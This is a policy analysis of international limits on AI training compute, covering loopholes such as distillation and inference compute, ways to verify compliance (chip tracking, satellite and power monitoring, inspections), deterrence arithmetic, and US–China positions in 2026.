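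A limit on individual runs would leave most of a company's research compute unrestricted. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Companies that could no longer make their final runs larger could put still more compute into finding efficient methods, and AI systems that do research could speed up that work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

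Epoch AI finds that the price of *running* a model at a fixed level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold yearly fall for frontier models on several kinds of test, and attributes only about threefold to more efficient algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Lower prices let more people use a dangerous model, but governments can't use them to work out how fast to lower a training limit.

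### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions or tasks, often with the reasoning written out, then removes the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which contain more information than the chosen word alone.

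The student needs less compute because it learns from clean, relevant examples instead of raw text from the web. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers normally count only the student's training, so a student could fall far below a limit that its teacher exceeded.

A developer can also distill a model without having its weights. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can be hard to detect afterwards. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

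Distillation does not, however, let developers surpass the best available teacher without using more compute. If nobody has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best existing model's abilities with less compute, but Ho points out that it does not make higher capabilities achievable at 10²⁵. How much distillation weakens a compute limit therefore depends on which models already exist. A limit of 10²⁷ would also restrict future teachers, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ would come after companies had trained models with about 500 times as much compute, which developers could use as teachers for new, legal models.

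Governments could add the compute used to train the teacher model to the student's total, or forbid training on the outputs of models above the limit. To enforce either rule, they would need to know where the student's training data came from.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

A limit that covers only the main training run would not restrict the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practices on tasks. This stage can add a great deal of capability. Ho lists an Epoch AI estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems step by step, matched ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute. On such tests, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do what had previously taken about 10²⁶.

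Counting compute from every stage of training would close the simplest gap, but developers could still train better models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI did this by focusing on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once OpenAI learned to use more of it in post-training, and a limit could still prevent that increase.

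Developers and users can also spend more compute each time they run a finished model, by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. This compute would not count toward a training limit. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for Llama 3.1 405B to write about 120 trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as it was trained on.

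There is little evidence on how much training extra reasoning and repeated attempts can replace. Ansari suggests that a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers once might require only 10²⁴ when it can reason for long enough and try repeatedly, but cites no measurement for these figures. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), call their own conversion "purely illustrative" and say it could differ between tasks. Repeated attempts probably help most when software can check the answer. This is more worrying for cyberattacks, where a program can test whether an exploit works, than for biological weapons, where somebody would have to do an experiment.

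Barnett argues that a model that is dangerous only when run with a great deal of compute may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This does not apply to a model that is dangerous with little compute, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on just a few.

### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run between data centers does not reduce the number of operations, so a limit on the whole run would still apply. Companies already split runs openly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

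Someone could hide a large run by splitting it among clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitoring rules. At the 40% rate, about 18 such clusters could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, while 10²⁶ would take around 1,800. In practice the run would need more clusters, because chips in separate buildings exchange data much more slowly than chips in one data center. Developers reduce this problem by letting each site train for a while before it shares its changes with the others, and by compressing what it sends.

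Distributed training works for smaller models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. At an estimated 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventeenth of MIRI's limit. This is weak evidence about what a government could do in secret, since Prime Intellect relied on volunteers and rented machines.

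Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers. But a lower threshold would subject many more chip owners to inspection, and a skilled operator might be able to disguise the transfers.

### Can governments repair a limit?

Defenders of compute thresholds answer many of these objections by pointing out that governments can change the number. The European Commission can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Bengio had also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the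 threshold in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

A compute ceiling meant to keep capabilities from growing would have to fall over time, but France and Germany want the EU threshold to rise. Each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before, and would affect many more developers. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP.

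The United States and China would also have to agree on every cut to the limit. They could fix a schedule in advance, but Ho's range for the rate of progress is so wide that the right limit after two years could be anywhere between 4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They could instead set the limit in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Such a limit would tighten automatically as methods improved, but the gain would be hard to measure because companies keep their best methods secret.

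A broader count of training compute is easier to write into a rule. California's law already adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, and the MIRI draft sets a separate limit for post-training. Rules about how models are used would be harder to enforce between governments. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce such rules and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, although 15 rely on technology already in commercial use.

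Capability tests, which Heim and Koessler wanted to combine with compute from the start, seem the most useful of the proposed repairs. Governments could test models trained just below the limit and lower the limit if those models came close to a dangerous ability. They would then be relying on direct evidence about risk instead of a guess about algorithmic progress.

But a test comes after training. If the test shows that a model is dangerous, a government may be unable to prove to its rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, which means setting the limit well below the level at which anyone expects danger. The wider this margin, the more harmless work the limit forbids. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example,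 would stop anyone from training Llama 3.1 405B again, although Meta has let people download it since 2024.

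## Could each side check that the other was complying?

With existing methods, each government could find most of the other's largest data centers and count most newly made chips. Neither could be sure that the other had no hidden chips, or confirm what a data center had computed without risking exposure of its secrets. Secretly finishing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take about 7,900 H100s, but a run of 10²⁴ would take only 79, so the difficulty of checking would depend largely on where the governments set the limit.

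Much of the later work on verification builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's design, governments track chips from the factory, each chip occasionally records a trace of its activity, and developers keep records that explain the traces. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues added network monitors, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. They point out that a government trying to cheat would target the weakest check. Perfect monitoring of declared data centers is therefore of little use if a government can hide another one.

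### Tracking chips from the factory

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Besides TSMC, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three makers of the special memory these chips need and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, ASML. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip's serial number. Every later owner would report where the chip was, and other inspectors would check that it was there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even under a low compute limit, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. As a last resort, governments could stop chip production.

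A chip register would reveal who buys chips and how many, which is sensitive for companies and more so for armed forces. It would miss the millions of chips sold before it began. It would also miss chips made in China unless Chinese factories admitted inspectors.

The American experience with export controls is not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and press investigations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them toward China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have detected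 only a quarter of the diverted chips.

Chinese and Malaysian customs records also don't match. Epoch AI found this September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have not had to hide much once the chips reach China, because selling them there is legal. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025).

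Tracking should work better under an agreement, since both governments would have promised to prosecute smugglers, but it would not help much if one of them was itself collecting the missing chips. Chips could also report their own locations, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could tamper with current chips or fake the GPS signal.

### Finding undeclared data centers

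Analysts can recognize a large data center on satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts but fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

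In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this relies on only one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images can add evidence, since a working data center stays at a steady temperature all day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both kinds of imaging as feasible within a year, but doubts that analysts could tell AI data centers from others. Satellites expose few new secrets, because both countries already photograph each other's territory.

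Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for AI data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, although so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests estimating a site's FLOP from its measured energy use. If each H100 and its supporting equipment draw one kilowatt, and the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 70 gigawatt-hours, as much as 6,500 American homes use in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses as much as 65 homes. Inspectors would need the host country's cooperation, or spies, to get the records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

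A government could try to hide a data center by building it underground, disguising it as a factory or putting it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that undersea cables could deliver the roughly 150 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need, and that seawater could cool them. Repairs would be much harder than on land, because many common faults require someone to replug or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s but cannot rule it out.

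### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start visiting sites soon, because visits need no new technology and have precedents in nuclear arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates site visits as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Shavit reduces the labor by sampling. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random, confirm that the owner still has those chips, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. With Shavit's assumptions, the number of chips to inspect each year is:

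n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 0.95q)

Here p is the desired chance of catching at least one chip from a banned run, and q is the share of all chips that the run would occupy for a year. The factor 0.95 is the chance that a chip in the run has recorded a trace within the past month.

A 90% chance of detecting a 10²⁵ FLOP training run hidden among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, requires about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

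The world had 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026. For that stock, the same formula gives about 15,000 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 15 people. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require 1.5 million inspections and 1,500 people. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock of chips, which has grown since then. All these numbers hold only if every chip is on the register and its log is accurate.

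Visitors would also see how a developer arranges its equipment. Shavit suggests that owners worried about this could remove the data storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

### Checking what the chips computed

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it has been training a model or running one for customers. Shavit proposes using the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to make this checkable. At random moments, the firmware copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. For every hash, the developer must later produce a record of the training that led to those weights, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training and compare the results.

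A developer that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP but declared 10²⁴ would have to invent a smaller training run that led to exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks this would be very difficult but does not prove it. Checking a declared run by repeating it is also hard, because repeated training rarely gives identical results. Developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights, so the results would have to be compared without inspectors seeing either. AI chips are also used for other work, such as climate modeling. Until someone can reliably tell such work from training, Shavit would leave some chips out of the system, and their owners could use them to cheat.

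Baker and colleagues propose external devices that governments could fit to existing chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would show how hard the chips were working. A small computing cluster guarded by both sides would then check whether the declared work explained the measurements. A tap that can read this traffic could also leak a model's weights, so both sides would have to inspect the devices closely before installing them. Baker and colleagues expect that a skilled cheat could get around both kinds of device until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

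*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a newer design that records the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world at a single connection. The two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trust. The recordings can serve as raw evidence for later checks, but the method does not detect undeclared chips.

Governments could also rely on security features inside the chips. Some chips already start only with approved software, and some can certify which program they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But China would have to trust chips designed by American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so inspectors would still have to look for damage.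 Owners might also have to replace many older chips.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Human sources are easier to use than new hardware. Governments could protect and reward employees who report violations, let inspectors interview staff, and use their own spies and intercepted communications. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to introduce, but cannot say how well they would work, which depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

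*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work alongside company staff, question them and examine the hardware would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a commercial laboratory whose employees change jobs often, but a secret government project could choose its staff for loyalty and threaten them with prison.

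Interviews can expose anything an employee knows, including secrets that have nothing to do with the limit. A country that collects intelligence may be unable to show its evidence without revealing a source, and it may know less than outsiders assume. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses American computing power unless it makes providers identify their customers.

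### How large a hidden stock would break a limit?

By the end of 2025, China had about two million H100-equivalents, including Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones. If the Chinese government kept a tenth of the smuggled chips (66,000 H100-equivalents) off the register and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 44 days.

Chips made in China could supply a hidden stock without any smuggling. One forecast put Huawei's chips at about a quarter of the computing power China would acquire in 2026, or very roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth of these left the factory but were never registered, they would reach the same limit in about five months.

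| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 (about the limit of satellite detection) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 20,000 (a tenth of Huawei's forecast supply) | 35 hours | 14 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 66,000 (a tenth of the smuggled chips) | 11 hours | 4 days | 44 days | 14 months |
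| 660,000 (all the smuggled chips) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 4 days | 44 days |

These times assume that the chips work together efficiently. 66,000 H100s would draw between 66 and 100 megawatts, so a single site housing them all would be large enough to find by satellite. Splitting them among seven to ten smaller sites would make them harder to find but would slow the training. Smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers and come in several models, which makes them awkward to combine.

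To rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of China's two million H100-equivalents, missing no more than 7,900. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could miss only 79. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million.

China would face an even larger task in the United States, which had around 14 million H100-equivalents by May 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. An inspector who knows which company owns a chip may still not know where it is.

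### How good does detection have to be?

Inspectors can deter cheating without finding every chip if they are likely enough to catch it and the punishment is severe enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, undetected cheating 5 and detected cheating 1. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 5(1 − p) + p on average, or 5 − 4p. Restraint is worth at least as much when p is one half or more.

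In general, with R for restraint, U for undetected cheating and D for detected cheating, detection must satisfy:

p ≥ (U − R) / (U − D)

| Situation | R | U | D | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Restraint is worth more | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Punishment is severe | 3 | 5 | −5 | 20% |
| Punishment is weak | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Cheating brings a large lead | 3 | 10 | 1 | 78% |
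| Cheating brings a decisive lead | 3 | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| Detection comes after the cheat has the model | 3 | 5 | 4 | No chance of detection is high enough |

The table's values are invented, but they show that the quality of monitoring needed depends heavily on what governments believe about AI. Fairly poor monitoring is enough if they expect a secret model to give them a modest advantage, but almost any monitoring would be inadequate if they expect it to decide who dominates the next century. The 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for chip smuggling would be too low in the starting case.

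The timing of detection matters because a side that cheats can copy a finished model and keep using it. Finding a hidden site by satellite a year later may justify punishment but does not undo the training. Even if inspectors discovered a 100-day run on day 80, the developer would already have done four fifths of the training.

False alarms also raise the detection rate needed. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government 10% of the time, and it then suffers the same punishment as a cheat, restraint in the starting case is worth only 2.8 and detection has to reach 55%. Combining three methods that each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat would raise the chance to 66%, provided that they fail independently. Satellites and site visits might fail together, because a government could defeat both by hiding its chips underground, but an engineer might still reveal the hidden chips.

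### Could monitoring expose a country to attack?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the information a government must reveal to show it is complying may also help its rival attack or overtake it. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they cannot reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

Their model makes the first requirement precise. A deal can deter secret cheating when:

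δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

A government that cheats pays k for each attempt, which succeeds with probability λ and is detected by the rival with probability τ. S is the total gain from having a deal, G is how much better off a government is if it cheats successfully than if it is punished, and δ measures how much governments value the future. A larger G or a smaller S requires a higher τ. The model assumes that the rival learns of a successful attempt immediately. This assumption fits a new weapon on display better than an AI model, which a government could use in secret for some time, so the requirement for AI is probably stricter.

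Verification can go wrong, as it did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, partly because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who searched his palaces for weapons would also have learned how he protected himself. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. By contrast, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because battleships under construction were hard to hide from spies and newspapers.

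The locations and approximate sizes of large data centers are often public, so a government gives away little by confirming them. Their contents are much more sensitive. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. For American companies, the worst danger is probably theft of a model's weights, since a rival that obtained them would not need to train its own model. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for secretive states, which suggests that China would have more to fear from inspectors than the United States would.

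The two governments could make compliance easier to check by limiting the size of data centers instead of individual training runs. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching those caps would take roughly 10,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, and a data center that large can be found by satellite if the chips are all in one place. But xAI's Colossus 2, an American data center, has about 15 times the computing speed allowed by the higher cap, so the United States would have to give up much of its lead in hardware.

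### Does it matter that the same chips have civilian and military uses?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since developed the argument by asking what kinds of technology governments can control. They argue that inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that this access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy.

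Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so many countries accept inspections of their reactors. Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit because ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons and the superpowers used space for many other purposes. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and think controls on its military uses will fail. They suggest governments regulate what states do with such technologies rather than which capabilities they possess.

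Their first problem is less serious for a compute limit, because the limit would apply to every large training run, whether the model was meant for missiles or medical research. But an inspector would still have to tell one large run from many small ones, or from ordinary use by customers, and could not do that from outside the building. The second problem applies fully, because the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a bank and an intelligence agency. Daley therefore places the computing power used for frontier AI between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

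Daley also warns that better monitoring tools can make an agreement harder to reach. AI systems that help inspectors spot a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected country then offers less data, doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement demand more access. The amount of access required is a political choice, as it was in the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley wants monitors that reveal only whether a country is complying and let that country check what they have collected. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that their methods would work against a determined state.

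The two governments could test such instruments together before either accepted a limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a joint US–Soviet verification experiment that helped later arms control agreements. Scientists preparing for a nuclear test ban spent two decades on similar work. That would be far too slow for AI, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that begin in national laboratories or unofficial exchanges.

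## Why have Washington and Beijing not agreed to a limit?

Neither government has yet received a proposal for a compute limit, though both have said a good deal about slowing AI in general. If a limit were proposed, weak verification would give either government a reason to reject it. Observers attribute the lack of a limit to causes ranging from rivalry to bureaucracy, and the evidence supports some of these explanations much better than others.

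### Washington's position

Trump opposes both slowing AI down and regulating it internationally. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump played down calls for the government to step in and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He has also argued that slowing down would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press story on the New York talks. Later in September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

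On the morning of 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump wrote in a social media post, which Roytburg quotes, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that the Justice Department could deal with any harm under existing law.

Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist regulation", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also says he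 opposed global rules. "Globalist" is more likely, since he had used the word at the United Nations. It is also a narrower objection, because it leaves room for strong domestic rules.

Bessent has given more practical reasons. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress. In May he had said that the two countries could hold AI talks because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and that he expected to put American practices and values into a protocol and then "roll those out to the world". A month later he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth's *America's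 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent does want some cooperation. In New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he outlined included no commitment to slow development.

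### Beijing's position

China's foreign ministry responded within two days to the American executives' call for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and that everyone should instead promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, so it is hard to tell how much he was objecting to the slowdown and how much to the chip restrictions.

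In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) take his reply as a rejection of slowing down, driven partly by fear of American containment. They doubt the position is permanent, because Chinese companies may start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, and Beijing could then change its mind.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that governments should set up early warning and emergency response systems and keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026). He also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. He said China's own AI should develop "with both speed and stability".

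At the conference China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which by September had 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The programs Xi announced there aimed to spread AI, with 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 of them. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China's official plan for global AI governance, published in July 2025, calls on countries to build computing power and data centers faster (Digital Watch, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

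No Chinese official is on record endorsing or rejecting a ceiling on training compute. The closest thing to a Chinese negotiating position is a commentary published by the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks. Many observers read it as a list of Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked the United States to separate real security threats from technological competition, and to show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such regulation would limit capabilities rather than training compute, and the commentary was not an official offer.

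Trump was about half right when he said that China shared his position. Neither government wants to slow down, but China says it wants global rules, preferably written through the United Nations, and Trump has promised to prevent them. Xi told him the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

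### Would a limit cost the United States its lead?

This fear is the best documented of the explanations, because American officials have stated it repeatedly in public. It is also reasonable for one kind of limit. If the two governments banned every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies, which have probably passed that figure already, could not make their largest runs any larger. Chinese developers could keep growing for some time, since training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of that compute. They would also have enough chips to reach the ceiling, since a run of that size needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and China has the equivalent of about two million. The American advantage in the size of training runs would gradually disappear.

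Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, which is an objection to a unilateral pause. The Center for American Progress reasoned that if he meant this, Chinese cooperation could change his calculation, but if he would oppose a mutual pause as well, China was not his real reason. Nobody can tell which is true until one government asks the other, and no published account shows that either has.

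### Would a limit keep China in second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. This fits China's long-standing refusal to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), a columnist recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one unnamed person's remark, but it is easy to see why Chinese officials would find the Soviet example unattractive.

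Whether a limit would keep China in second place depends on whether it applies to each training run or to each country's total compute. An equal ceiling on each run would let Chinese companies train models as large as the American ones, but the United States would still have about seven times as many chips. At 40% of their rated speed, the American stock of 14 million H100-equivalents could complete about 480 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and the Chinese stock about 70. In practice many of these chips serve customers, but American companies could also use the surplus for experiments or to run far more AI systems as researchers. A limit on total compute, set at today's proportions, would commit China to having about a seventh as much as the United States.

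Both governments also have to guess how the race would go without a limit. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the future ratio of US computing power to the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
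| Supervised access for Chinese firms to American compute | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement of controls on chips and rented compute | 12× | 17× | 5× |

In three of the four outcomes, China is relatively better off in 2030 than in 2027. A Chinese leader who trusts the country's chipmakers would therefore rather wait than agree to a fixed ratio now. An American leader who expects slow Chinese chipmaking and strict controls would also prefer to wait. The two governments could be optimistic for opposite reasons, and then no ratio would be acceptable to both.

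### Do export controls make a limit look like containment?

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its strictest chip rules of Trump's second term. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* says they restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reported that the rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centers outside China, which they could generally do until then. Goujon and Reynolds add that the rules require export licenses for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where smuggling is a particular risk, and make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A week later the department added to its trade blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud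 company suspected of diverting chips, and six other Southeast Asian firms.

According to Goujon and Reynolds, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rules. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so his Chinese counterparts would hear about shared risks from the official who had just cut off their companies' access to rented chips.

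Advocates of slowing AI development in the United States have themselves linked it to chip controls. Amodei wants to slow the frontier and keep the controls. Rhodium explains the reasoning: if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can slow down only if someone slows China down too. This looks prudent to Washington, but to Beijing it looks like a plan in which China slows down and still gets no chips. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), which covered the Shanghai conference, also reported in its headline that Xi chided the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

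There is some evidence against giving the controls too much weight as an explanation. They did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a dialogue in May or an incident channel in September, and Trump and Xi met on schedule after the November rules. Beijing has also been turning down chips it could buy. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the best that China may buy under license. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported Chinese orders for more than two million of them, but Bessent described a "paucity of orders" in the November interview carried by AsiaOne. He thought China was trying to build its own supply instead. The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that China's drive for self-sufficiency was much older than the American controls on AI chips.

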